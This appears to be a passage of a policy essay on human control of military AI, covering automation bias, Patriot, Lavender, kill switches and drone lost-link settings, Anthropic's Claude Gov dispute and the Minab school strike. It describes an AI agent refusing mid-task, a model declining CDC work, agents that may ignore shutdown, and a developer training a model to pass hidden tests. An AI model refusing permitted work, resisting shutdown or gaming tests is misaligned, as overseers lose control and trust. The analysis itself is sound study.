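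Rogers therefore had an accurate source of information but received most of it through a team that had already made up its mind. The investigators wrote that he might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's combat system. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff doubted that the altitude error was decisive, because the aircraft had taken off from a military airfield, was flying toward the ship and did not answer warnings.

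According to the official report, the ship's Aegis combat system could not identify types of aircraft, so people had to make that judgment. The crew contradicted the system's altitude data. The report does not support the claim in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) that Aegis correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected its output.

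The larger dispute is over whether the United States shot the airliner down deliberately, as Iran alleged. The investigators rejected that charge, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. They found no negligence by American personnel and partly blamed Iran for letting an airliner fly near the fighting. Since the US military was investigating itself, those conclusions about fault deserve more caution than the data from the tapes.

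### Experiments on automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The opposite mistake, rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine, is *algorithm aversion*.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested both with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail, with parts of the picture hidden. An "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" then recommended an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their own.

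They did so 23% of the time. With advice from the AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for people with a little, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think people who know a little about AI overestimate it, while people who know more understand its limits.

These rates include switches to a correct answer, which are good uses of the advice, as well as switches to a wrong one. Participants had also got only 2.65 of five practice rounds right on average, barely better than guessing, so deferring was often sensible.

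In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the advice against the picture, the cadets followed wrong AI advice an estimated 8.3% of the time and the civilians 18.2%. These estimates adjust for age, sex, attitudes to AI and practice scores. The adjustment matters because the cadets scored 77% in practice and the civilians 52%.

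This is encouraging, but it does not prove that military training made the difference. West Point selects its students, and chatbots became common in the three years between the two surveys.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. That figure probably overstates distrust, because the cadet trials seem to include rounds where the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer and there was nothing to change. They analysed 516 cadet trials, which is about the total number of easy rounds in which cadets got any AI advice.

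The experiments resemble in-the-loop approval more than supervision, because participants had to answer every time. When supervisors on the loop fail, they typically do nothing while the machine makes a mistake, and Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not measure this. The participants also weren't tired or under fire.

A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more of these errors when the automation was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. People may therefore supervise a more accurate model less well. Such a model could still cause fewer wrong attacks overall, but the operator's catch rate in the worked example would fall below 70%.

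Unlike the one-word answers in these experiments, a language model's advice can include reasons for its answer. Mark Steyvers and colleagues found in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025) that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers, even when the answers were no more accurate. Their participants judged answers to quiz-style questions, not targets, but an officer reading a fluent paragraph about why a truck is hostile could easily make the same mistake.

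### Which remedies work

Training helps if it teaches people when to doubt the machine. Before 2003, the Army drilled Patriot crews in routines. Afterwards, it taught them that the system can be wrong and how to question its classifications. But it did not make the training much longer, and it kept moving people to other jobs before they became experts. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar mistakes still happened in tests whenever events did not go as expected. It is also hard to train for the rare, extreme situations in which a supervisor matters most.

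Forced delays help when new information arrives during the delay and somebody uses it. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado. The standby procedure did not save the F-18, because nobody used the pause to check the track before an ambiguous order ended it. Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed a five-second minimum, which is better than two seconds but too short to help an operator who needs 20.

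**Limits on targets and areas** do not depend on anyone's attention. The British inquiry thought Patriot's criteria should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. A Patriot set up that way might never have shown the Tornado to its crew as a missile. The air base could similarly stop its gun from firing into the corridor its own aircraft use. The drawback is that an enemy may fly down the corridor or use a missile the criteria don't cover.

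**Displays** can make a mistake easier to see. The large screens on the *Vincennes* did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so the crew had to compare successive altitudes during a gunfight. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs recommended that the Navy consider adding this information to the display, according to the US Department of Defense.

A display can also show how uncertain the machine is. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI's answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right, though they still followed some wrong answers. On a Patriot screen, a symbol might similarly mean "missile, or possibly a descending aircraft".

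The usefulness of such a display depends on how accurately the machine estimates its own uncertainty, and the display gives a busy operator one more thing to read. Operators may also need training to use it. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when they were told the adviser was well tested and in 4.6% when they were told it was still in testing. The young civilians hardly reacted to this information.

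### When waiting costs lives

Missile defence provides the strongest case against closer human control. Despite his criticism, Hawley thinks a high level of automation is clearly necessary against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, because people would be overwhelmed if they had to approve each shot. He also warns against supervisors who trust the machine too little and hold it back.

After the F-18 was lost, the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required its own approval for every shot. There is often too little time to get approval before a ballistic missile hits, so in Hawley's view the decision took Patriot out of combat. Fortunately, there were no more ballistic missiles to intercept. In 1987, the crew of the American frigate *Stark* did not fire at two incoming Iraqi missiles before they hit the ship, killing 37 sailors. The investigators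 listed the *Stark* among the influences on Rogers's decision a year later.

At the air base, requiring approval for each shot protects friendly aircraft but leaves more drones unstopped. Suppose eleven of the twelve tracks are attacking drones and one is a friendly aircraft. If the gun fires by itself and the operator can check only three tracks, the friendly aircraft has an 82.5% chance of coming under fire. If the gun needs approval for each shot and the operator checks just as carefully, that chance falls to 7.5%. But the operator then doesn't get to nine of the tracks within the minute, and on average about eight of those are drones. If each drone could kill several people at the base, requiring approval would probably cause more deaths than it prevented.

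The balance depends on what else is in the sky. Patriot's automatic mode used logic from Safeguard, an earlier system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where almost nothing friendly flies. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft. Hawley argues that the Army adopted the automatic mode for Patriot without thinking hard enough about this difference.

One compromise is to let the weapon fire automatically at missiles but require human approval for anything that might be an aircraft. This would help in many cases, but it depends on the system classifying them correctly. In 2003, Patriot classified the Tornado as a missile and reported a nonexistent missile near the F-18, so the compromise would not have saved either aircraft without better classification.

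### Does approval before each attack solve the problem?

The advantage of putting a person in the loop is that the weapon does not fire if the operator is distracted or runs out of time, whereas an on-the-loop weapon fires anyway. This is valuable wherever holding fire is safe, as it usually is when the target is a parked vehicle or a house.

Even when a person must approve an attack, they can stop a mistaken one only if they notice and understand the mistake. By the British account, the Patriot crew launched at the Tornado themselves, and Rogers personally decided to fire on the airliner. The people involved had minutes or less to respond to an apparent threat, so these cases don't show how well people decide when they aren't under threat.

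In an investigation excerpted by Longreads (2024), the journalist Yuval Abraham described Lavender, an Israeli system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. It gave almost everyone there a score from 1 to 100, and its list reached as many as 37,000 people at one point, according to Fortune (2024). Intelligence officers said the army knew Lavender was right only about 90% of the time. One said that people often acted as a "rubber stamp" and that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man.

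If the 90% accuracy figure applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were not militants. Checking a target's sex would catch a woman listed by mistake but not a male rescue worker, and Lavender's data reportedly included some civil defence workers. A supervisor who checks only the target's sex approves the attack without checking whether the target is a militant, which is the judgment most likely to be wrong.

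The account is disputed. The officers are anonymous, and Fortune could not verify what they said. According to The Conversation, the Israeli military replied that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" of each target. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by The Washington Post, think the claim about seconds per target was probably wrong. They think the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders chose to accept.

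Longer reviews would not be enough to prevent bad attacks if commanders accept weak evidence as a matter of policy. An officer could review each target for an hour, apply the policy correctly and still approve people who are not militants. The officer would also need a stricter standard of evidence and the authority to reject names that failed it.

Anthropic's restriction permits this kind of use. The protection a person's approval gives depends on how much time the military allows for the decision. At 20 seconds each, one officer could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At half an hour each, the review would take 18,500 hours, or roughly a year's work for ten people, which a large army could staff.

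## Who can switch a military AI model off, and what happens then?

A supervisor who spots a bad attack in time still needs a way to stop it. People use "kill switch" to mean at least three things. An operator can order a weapon to abort. Engineers can build in limits that end a mission when its time is up, the weapon leaves its permitted area or radio contact is lost. A developer may be able to disable or alter its model, and the Department of Defense said it feared Anthropic might do this.

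*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) finds that American policy includes both a person's power to abort an engagement and limits built into a weapon's design. The developer's power to switch off a model is different because it belongs to a company outside the chain of command.

### The operator's abort

The operator or a commander can trigger an abort. The signal takes a fraction of a second over a direct radio link, so almost all the delay comes from the time a person needs to notice a problem and decide whether to abort.

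An abort is most useful while the weapon is waiting. The Center for the Study of the Drone's *Loitering Munitions* (2017) explains that a loitering munition gives its operator time to decide when and what to strike. A munition that starts its dive 500 metres away at 50 metres per second leaves the operator ten seconds to abort, and in the last two or three a change of course may only move the explosion to a neighbouring house. An abort at the air base stops a gun's next burst but not the bullets already fired.

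An abort command fails whenever the communications link to the weapon fails. Security checks can also block it. Engineers have to make each weapon check that the command is genuine, because an enemy who could forge it could switch off a whole force. If a crew loads the wrong codes, the weapon will reject its real operator's command too.

### Automatic limits

The military and its integrator set the automatic limits before launch, and these limits work without a radio signal. A time limit is the most reliable because an enemy can't jam a clock on board the weapon, but someone may set it too long. If a ceasefire begins just after launch, a radar-hunting weapon with a four-hour limit and no radio link may keep seeking targets for almost four hours.

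An area limit works only if the weapon can determine its position accurately. *DesCert* (2022), which analyses the failures of a small drone, notes that the drone's position estimate drifts when it loses GPS and has to rely on its motion sensors. If the estimate is 500 metres off, a boundary drawn 300 metres from a village may not protect it. An enemy may jam GPS and the radio link together, which makes the area limit less reliable just when the operator can no longer abort.

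A limit on lost contact has to specify how long the signal must be missing before contact counts as lost. The drone in *DesCert* treats the link as lost after three seconds without a "heartbeat", a regular signal from the ground station. A munition diving at 50 metres per second covers 150 metres in that time, so if jamming starts in the last three seconds before impact, the limit never takes effect. With a much shorter threshold, the weapon would break off its attack at every brief interruption in the signal.

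### A drone that loses its link

Suppose an operator approves an attack on a military truck, and the armed drone loses contact a minute before the strike. What the drone does next depends on a setting someone chose on the ground.

An aircraft that loses its link to the operator could **continue** its mission. DeltaQuad's *Data Link Loss Failsafe Trigger*, a page from a drone maker's manual, warns that its Evo Tactical drone does this by default on planned missions. The company expects crews to lose contact when they fly with the "stealth switch" on. In *Stochastic High Fidelity Autonomous Fixed Wing Aircraft Flight Simulator* (2023), an aircraft without a link likewise follows the last objectives it received until it lands or contact returns. This setting prevents an enemy from stopping an attack simply by jamming the link, but the objectives can go out of date. If an ambulance stops beside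 a targeted truck, an operator who sees it on another camera can't call off the attack.

A drone that loses contact could **loiter**. The drone in *DesCert* flies to a preset point and circles while it tries to restore five seconds of unbroken contact. Circling gives the operator of an armed drone another chance to reconnect, but it drains the battery and exposes the drone to enemy fire. If the link stays down, the drone eventually has to do something else. DeltaQuad warns that if the crew has disabled the lost-link setting and contact drops while the drone is paused, the drone stays paused and the pilot can't give it new commands.

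A drone that loses contact could **return**. The one in *DesCert* flies home and ends its mission if contact doesn't come back, or after the third interruption even if the link has recovered. That is sensible for a camera drone, but an armed one carries a live warhead towards its own side and may lead the enemy to the launch site. Gun crews at the air base may also mistake it for an attacker. George Mason University's *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology* points out that makers and operators use different lost-link procedures, which makes the aircraft harder for air traffic controllers to predict, and a gun crew would have the same problem with less time to solve it.

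Finally, the weapon could **disarm itself**. *Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV* (2021) describes a drone that hovers during a brief loss of contact and returns after a permanent one. It stops its engines and opens a parachute only if it can neither keep flying nor land safely. DeltaQuad's "lockdown" setting cuts the motors. These measures stop an aircraft but don't disarm a warhead, so a weapon also needs a mechanism that makes its fuze safe. If that mechanism fails, a child could find the live explosive. Even if it works, the enemy may recover an intact drone and any model it carries.

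Suppose, using invented numbers, that 40 of every 100 drones on approved attacks lose contact in the last minute, and that operators with a working link would have called off 1 attack in 20. If the 40 drones continue, they carry out 2 attacks that a person would have stopped. If they break off, the force loses 38 attacks that a person would have let go ahead. Breaking off looks clearly better when the targets are trucks that the force can attack tomorrow, but it may not be when they are launchers about to fire on a city.

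A drone's response to losing contact can change during a mission. It could return if it loses contact before anyone has approved a target, and continue after approval only where the commander has good reason to think there are no civilians. In the last two seconds before impact, continuing may be the safest choice in any location, because a drone that swerves will still come down somewhere.

A weapon that relies on a model in a data centre has one more connection that can break. If the model chooses the weapon's targets and someone switches it off, the weapon is in much the same position as a drone with a jammed radio. Switching off the model is safe only if the engineers have designed the weapon to do something safe without it.

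### Where the model runs

Whether a developer has a kill switch depends mostly on whose computers the model runs on.

| Where the model runs | Who can see its use | Who can stop it | How a corrected version arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's cloud | The customer, and the developer if the contract allows | Either of them, almost at once | The developer installs it |
| Closed government network | The military and whoever runs the network for it | The same people | The military approves it before use |
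| The weapon itself | The operator, while the link lasts | The operator, or the automatic limits | Technicians load it onto each weapon |

A developer that runs a model in its own cloud can close an account or change a filter in minutes. But it can't see the battlefield from the requests it receives, so it might cut off a unit that was defending itself. A rule that blocks a forbidden use in one place could also stop harmless work in many others.

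Many military models run on closed networks. The Next Web describes these as systems isolated from the public internet that the military uses for mission planning, intelligence analysis and weapons targeting. Google gives the Pentagon access on these networks through an API, which lets the customer's software send requests to a model. Running a model on such a network doesn't by itself let its developer see those requests.

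OpenAI says that deploying its models only in the cloud and running its own classifiers will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. If this works as described, OpenAI has something much closer to a kill switch than Anthropic ever had. The published terms leave open whether OpenAI's classifiers can block a request immediately or only flag it for staff.

A model installed on the weapon itself is the hardest to withdraw. If a developer finds a serious fault after a force has loaded the model onto 5,000 drones, someone has to update or ground all 5,000, including any already at the front.

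### What Anthropic could do to Claude Gov

Claude Gov reached the department through other companies' platforms. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's only role in deployment was to provide the model to the department or a prime contractor. After that, the company could not access the model, alter it, shut it down or read the department's prompts. In its brief to the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic added that it could not operate the classifiers or other monitoring tools around the model. It could influence the military's use of Claude only before deployment.

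A deployed Claude model doesn't change by itself, because its weights are fixed once Anthropic has delivered it. This contradicts Emil Michael's written claim that Claude could "degrade as new data is introduced" by the company. A fixed model can still become less useful as the war changes, for example when an enemy adopts new decoys.

Two Anthropic executives, who have an interest in the matter, supplied most of this evidence, but the government offered nothing to contradict them. The department had audited its Anthropic software for malicious or unintended intrusions, and the government's lawyers did not claim that the audit had found any.

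Anthropic could therefore enforce its usage policy only as a contract. If an officer had used Claude to run an autonomous weapon, the company might have heard about it from a contractor or a journalist, or not at all. It could then have complained, sued or withheld the next model, but none of these would have stopped the weapon.

The lack of remote access is also a disadvantage for the military. If Anthropic had discovered a dangerous fault in a model it had already delivered, it could only have warned the department and hoped that someone there would switch it off. The department had that power, though its chief information officer allowed 180 days to remove Claude from all of its systems.

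### Does training the next version amount to control?

The D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's exclusion because the company trains each new version of Claude, not because of any remote switch. Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the majority found it reasonable to fear that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design".

Training gives a developer lasting influence, because nobody can read a model's weights and list everything it will refuse. According to Bloomberg Government, Judge Katsas worried at the May hearing that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Judge Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

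But training would make a poor kill switch. Anthropic would have to build in the refusal well in advance, without knowing which operation it would affect, and then get it through the department's tests. Those tests would probably catch a refusal broad enough to disrupt many operations, while one narrow enough to escape them would depend on a rare cue that the company couldn't count on appearing at the right moment. The department also decides when to install a new version, and the old one keeps working until then.

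In California, the government conceded that Anthropic's Claude is no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model.

### An overcautious model

A model could also refuse a task at a bad moment even if no one planned it, as the commercial version of Claude did when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used it. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that standard versions may refuse to work with classified material, and that it trained Claude Gov to handle such material better.

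A refusal does the most damage when an agent is partway through a task. Suppose an agent at the air base is moving the guns' coverage from the east side to the west in ten steps. At the sixth step, it reads a report that people are sheltering under the new line of fire and refuses to continue, leaving both sides without cover.

Engineers can limit this damage with software outside the model. The software could hold all ten steps until the agent has planned them, then carry out all or none of them. If the agent stops responding, a simple program could rank the drones by speed and distance instead. Researchers also study whether AI agents comply when told to shut down, but someone who can cut a model's power or its access to tools doesn't have to rely on its compliance.

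Training a model to refuse almost nothing would make such interruptions rarer, but the model would then be more likely to carry out a mistaken order, or one that an enemy had planted in a report. The refusal in the example might have been right, and an officer should at least see the reason for it.

### What the military can do

The department could give each new version a set of lawful requests and count the refusals. It already tests new models with prompts that imitate real tasks, so this would be a modest addition. The set has to be large. If a model refuses 1 lawful request in 1,000, a test of 300 requests has about a 74% chance of missing the problem, and a test of 3,000 has a 5% chance. At that rate, a headquarters that sends 2,000 lawful requests a day would have about two refused.

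Running 3,000 prompts costs little money. The greater burden is on the officers' time, because they have to write realistic requests, judge the answers and repeat the work for every release. They would also have to keep the requests secret from the developer, which could otherwise train the model to pass.

Another remedy is for the military to keep the approved model, unchanged, on its own servers and run it alongside its replacement for a few weeks. Claude Gov suits this well because it doesn't change after delivery. The military would have to pay for extra computing, and the old model's flaws would remain, giving enemies longer to discover them. It would also need a contract that lets it keep using the old version if the developer leaves. The D.C. Circuit's concern about ageing models is serious over several years, but less so over the months it takes to change suppliers.

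A second supplier protects against both refusals and withdrawals. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said avoiding dependence on a single vendor was a priority, according to Tom's Hardware. But a backup helps in an emergency only if engineers have already connected it to the same data and tested it for the same jobs, so the military pays for much of that work twice. Two models may also refuse the same requests if their developers trained them in similar ways. For the gun at the air base, the best backup may be the simple ranking program, because it will never refuse, although it is worse than a language model at using a report about decoys.

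The department could limit these costs by finding out where a refusal would endanger an operation and requiring a backup only there. Bot Mutiny reported that the D.C. Circuit let Hegseth skip that kind of inquiry for Claude because of the "delay, expense, and uncertainty" it would involve. But the department still has to conduct that inquiry for the models that replace Claude, since they can refuse requests too.

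## Who in the military answers for an unlawful attack made with AI?

Under international law, courts can hold three parties responsible for the same unlawful attack: the state whose forces carried it out, the commander who ordered it or failed to prevent it, and the operator of the weapon. The state can owe compensation. The commander and operator can go to prison, but usually only if a prosecutor proves what they knew or intended.

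Suppose the gun at the air base is firing by itself and shoots down a civilian light aircraft that has strayed into range, killing four people. Nobody at the base wanted or expected this.

### The state

A state is responsible for conduct that is legally its own and breaches one of its obligations, according to the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. What the gun does clearly counts as the state's conduct. The Hague Convention of 1907 on land warfare, which binds the United States, makes a state responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces". Those acts include switching on a machine as well as pulling a trigger.

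The breach is harder to establish. A victim does not have to show that the state intended harm, but some of the obligations only require the state to take care. For example, attackers must do everything feasible to check that a target is military. If the base did that and the gun still fired at the light aircraft, the state may not have broken any rule.

Victims also have few places to bring a claim. Courts in one country generally cannot judge another country's military acts, and the International Court of Justice can hear a case only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. Iran sued the United States there after the USS *Vincennes* shot down Flight 655. The two governments settled in 1996, so the court never ruled on whether the United States had broken the law. Under the settlement, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting responsibility.

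### What a prosecutor has to prove

The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, requires "intent and knowledge" for most crimes. The accused must have meant to cause the result or known that it would follow in the ordinary course of events. Someone who honestly mistakes a civilian for a soldier lacks that knowledge, even if the mistake was careless.

Other courts and legal systems accept a lower degree of fault. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in 2003 that recklessness, meaning consciously taking a serious risk, is enough for the crime of attacking civilians. American military law also punishes killings that result from ordinary negligence.

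| Crime or form of responsibility | What the prosecutor must prove about the accused's mind | The gun shoots down the light aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Directing an attack at civilians (Rome Statute) | Meant to attack people they knew were civilians | Not met |
| Launching an attack that does excessive civilian harm (Rome Statute) | Knew the harm would be clearly excessive | Not met |
| Attacking civilians (Yugoslavia tribunal) | Intent or recklessness | Met only if the accused knew of a serious risk and ignored it |
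| Command responsibility (Rome Statute) | Knew, or should have known, that subordinates were committing crimes | Not met unless a subordinate committed a crime |
| Negligent homicide (US military law) | Failed to take reasonable care | Possibly met |

Command responsibility has the lowest mental requirement in the Rome Statute, since a commander can be guilty for what they should have known. But it applies to crimes by subordinates, and a weapon is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime. If the operator had no guilty state of mind, the operator committed no crime that the commander could be held responsible for failing to prevent.

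So if nobody foresaw an error, nobody acted with intent or knowledge, or even recklessly, because recklessness requires awareness of the risk. But after the first accident, a commander who hears about the light aircraft and leaves the gun in the same mode the next night knows about the risk.

### The duty to review new weapons

A state may have a duty to look for faults of this kind before it uses a new weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that have joined the protocol to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of any new weapon, "means or method of warfare" in some or all circumstances. Reviewers consider, for example, whether soldiers can aim the weapon at a specific military target and limit its effects. The United States has not joined the protocol and reviews weapons under its own policy.

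Lawyers can review a new artillery shell from its specifications and test results. To review a gun that an AI model controls, they also need to know how often the model confuses light aircraft with drones, and in what conditions.

Governments might not review software that only recommends targets, because it is not a weapon. The words "means or method" seem broad enough to include a new way of choosing what to attack, but governments rarely publish their reviews, so outsiders can't tell how many governments read the words that way.

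Reviews also create evidence. If a review of the air base's gun recorded that it mistakes light aircraft for drones at dusk, nobody who had read the review could call the error unforeseen. A commander who never received the review would have a better defence, and anyone who had withheld it would come under suspicion.

### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think the problem goes deeper than the definitions of crimes. Andreas Matthias introduced the term in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), which is about learning machines in general. Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Together their arguments run roughly as follows:

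1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they could control or foresee it.
2. A machine that learns from experience can act in ways that neither its makers nor its users can control or foresee.
3. If such a machine kills the wrong people, it is therefore unfair to hold its makers or users responsible.
4. The machine cannot be responsible either, because nobody can meaningfully punish it.
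5. So nobody is responsible for those deaths.
6. Fighting a war justly requires that someone can answer for the deaths it causes.
7. So armies should not use such machines.

Matthias argues that there is a responsibility gap, and Sparrow adds points about punishment and just war. Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for adults to control them fully but are too young to be blamed themselves.

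Matthias and Sparrow were writing about machines more independent than most current weapons. A language model whose weights stay fixed after delivery does not learn in the field, but their argument still applies to it because its developer cannot predict everything it will do.

### Replies to the argument

One reply is that commanders are responsible for the risks they accept. They can foresee that errors will happen, even if they can't predict a particular one. Anthropic has said publicly that its models are not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, so a commander who used one for that purpose could hardly claim to be surprised by a failure.

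Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 100 entries on a target list is wrong and a commander orders attacks on 1,000 of them. On average, ten attacks will hit the wrong place. If the errors are independent, the chance that every target is right is about 1 in 23,000. The commander has accepted about ten mistakes in exchange for speed, and it seems fair to make the commander justify that decision.

Criminal law deals with this badly because a prosecutor normally has to prove what the accused knew about a particular attack. If each of the 1,000 targets is 99% likely to be right, a commander can be almost certain that the campaign will hit civilians by mistake without knowing that any one attack will.

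States could also agree to pay regardless of fault. In *War Torts* (2016), the law professor Rebecca Crootof proposes making states liable for serious violations of the law of war by autonomous weapons, even if no individual acted with criminal intent. There is a precedent in space law, where a 1972 convention requires a state that launches an object into space to pay for any damage it does on the ground, whether or not anyone was careless. State liability would help victims most, but governments would have to consent to it, and a rich one might treat the payments as a routine expense. It would also only half meet Sparrow's demand, because the state would pay for the deaths but no individual would be held responsible.

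Legislators could instead make serious negligence in targeting a crime. The usual objection is that soldiers who fear prison for honest mistakes will hesitate, and hesitation also gets people killed. This objection is strong for an operator with two seconds to decide, but much weaker for officials who had months to test a system, choose its settings and decide how many people would check its output. Legislators could therefore limit the crime to people who had time to consider their decisions.

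These replies narrow the gap a great deal, leaving only errors that occur despite honest testing and careful use and that nobody had reason to expect. Such an error resembles a hidden defect in a missile, for which people already accept that sometimes no one is to blame. Sparrow could answer that an ordinary missile doesn't choose its victims. But most of the apparent gap comes from rules that require intent, and governments can change those rules.

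### The moral crumple zone

People may also blame the wrong person. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, calls this problem the "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article of that name. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In a complex automated system, the nearest human can absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the system and the institution behind it. Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447. Public accounts of both focused on the operators' mistakes.

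The Patriot officer whom an Army board wanted to reprimand for the loss of an F-18 in 2003 fits the description.

Requiring a person to approve each attack can make this worse. If an officer has 20 seconds per target and sees only the software's conclusion, the approval adds little protection for civilians but records the officer as the person who approved the attack. Automation bias makes a careless approval more likely, and the organisation that set the pace can then blame the officer.

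The officer who approved the attack is sometimes at fault, depending on whether they had enough time to check, information from outside the AI system, and the authority to refuse. An officer who had all three and approved the attack without checking deserves much of the blame.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during the school day. The local prosecutor said 156 people died, including 120 schoolchildren. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026).

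Earlier totals were higher. OHCHR's *UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Volker Türk statement* (2026), a March speech, gives a reported 168 victims, and Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) put the number above 170 in May.

The school stood beside a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. It had once been inside the compound, but satellite images show a wall between the two by 2016.

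The United States has not formally accepted responsibility for the strike. President Trump at first blamed Iran, but video and debris point to American Tomahawk cruise missiles, which no other country in the war uses. According to Shalev, Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, acknowledged in May that American investigators had linked the strike to a US missile.

Most of what the public knows about the cause comes from unnamed officials. The New York Times reported in March that the inquiry's preliminary findings pointed to outdated coordinates from the Defense Intelligence Agency. CNN reported in July that users had ignored warnings from intelligence systems that the information was old. In September, Bloomberg's sources described a series of preventable failures, including gaps in the information about the site, cuts to civilian-protection staff, and too much reliance on AI. These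 accounts are consistent with each other, but they may share some sources.

Anzalone (2026) writes in *UN Report* that the UN mission, which published its findings in September, concluded that the United States had "intentionally targeted" the school building. This wording is accurate but easy to misread. The mission found that the building was the intended point of impact, and had not been hit by a stray missile or damaged by a strike next door. It found the attackers' state of mind to be reckless, because they were aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and went ahead.

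The mission therefore had "reasonable grounds" to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It reached the same view of a strike on a sports centre in Lamerd, and the two attacks together killed at least 178 civilians, according to The New Indian Express' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026).

"Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. The mission also worked without American records, because the US government did not answer its three letters. But the mission also accused the Iranian government of crimes against humanity, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026).

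### AI's part in the strike

According to Klare, senior officials said the military relied on the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets in the campaign and help choose the weapons. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that, with Maven's help, American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That is about one every 86 seconds, although planners had probably prepared many of the targets well in advance.

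Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). "Recommended" could mean that a model picked the building out of satellite images, that the software moved an old entry up a list, or that it only displayed a target analysts had chosen years earlier. The error would be new in the first case but already in the database in the other two.

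No public evidence shows that Claude handled this target. In *Kill Chain*, Baker (2026) argues that early coverage was wrong to ask whether Claude had chosen the school, because the targeting ran on Maven. This correction is useful but separates Claude from Maven too sharply. The military later removed Anthropic's products from Maven, so Claude had been part of that system. Its role in the system on 28 February is unknown outside the government and its contractors.

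| Claim | Evidence | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American missiles hit the school | Video, debris, Cooper's statement | Established, though not formally admitted |
| The school building was the aim point | UN mission, pattern of damage | Well supported |
| The target data was out of date | Unnamed officials | Reported by several outlets, not officially confirmed |
| Maven recommended the site | Bloomberg | Reported, not officially confirmed |
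| Claude played a part | None public | Unknown |
| A person made the final decision | Belief of the retired general David Petraeus | Likely, but nobody has said publicly who or how |
| The attack was a war crime | UN mission's "reasonable grounds" | An official finding that no court has tested |

Amodei has said he does not know whether Claude played a part, and that such a use would not have crossed Anthropic's red lines. The second statement fits the company's restriction on attacks without human oversight, since a person apparently approved this attack.

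The remark shows that the restriction has little to do with whether an attack is lawful. A military could follow Anthropic's usage policy exactly and still commit a war crime. Whether a developer owes the victims anything is a separate legal question.

### Who could answer for Minab

The case against the state is the strongest. If the coordinates were years old and users ignored warnings, the United States did not do everything feasible to verify the target. Human Rights Watch's *Middle East conflict attacks on civilians and harms to children must end* (2026) said in March that the United States appeared not to have done so. This argument does not depend on anyone's intent and hardly depends on AI.

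Commanders' responsibility depends heavily on who knew about the warnings. Bloomberg's sources said that Trump's demand for an overwhelming assault had shortened the time for compiling targets. An officer who speeds up the work while fewer people check it takes a greater risk of error, but to prove recklessness, a prosecutor would have to show that the officer understood that risk.

Iranian media were reporting the strike on the school by 1:47 p.m. that day, and more missiles hit the area at about 2:30. The research group Forensic Architecture argues that American forces had a chance to reconsider in between. A commander who had seen those reports would find it much harder to plead an honest mistake.

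The sailors who launched the missiles probably had coordinates and an order, and no reason to suspect that the target was a school. An analyst who dismissed a warning may have been negligent. That analyst is also the most likely to end up in the moral crumple zone, because a dismissed warning is easier to trace than a decision to cut staff or shorten a deadline, which is spread over many meetings.

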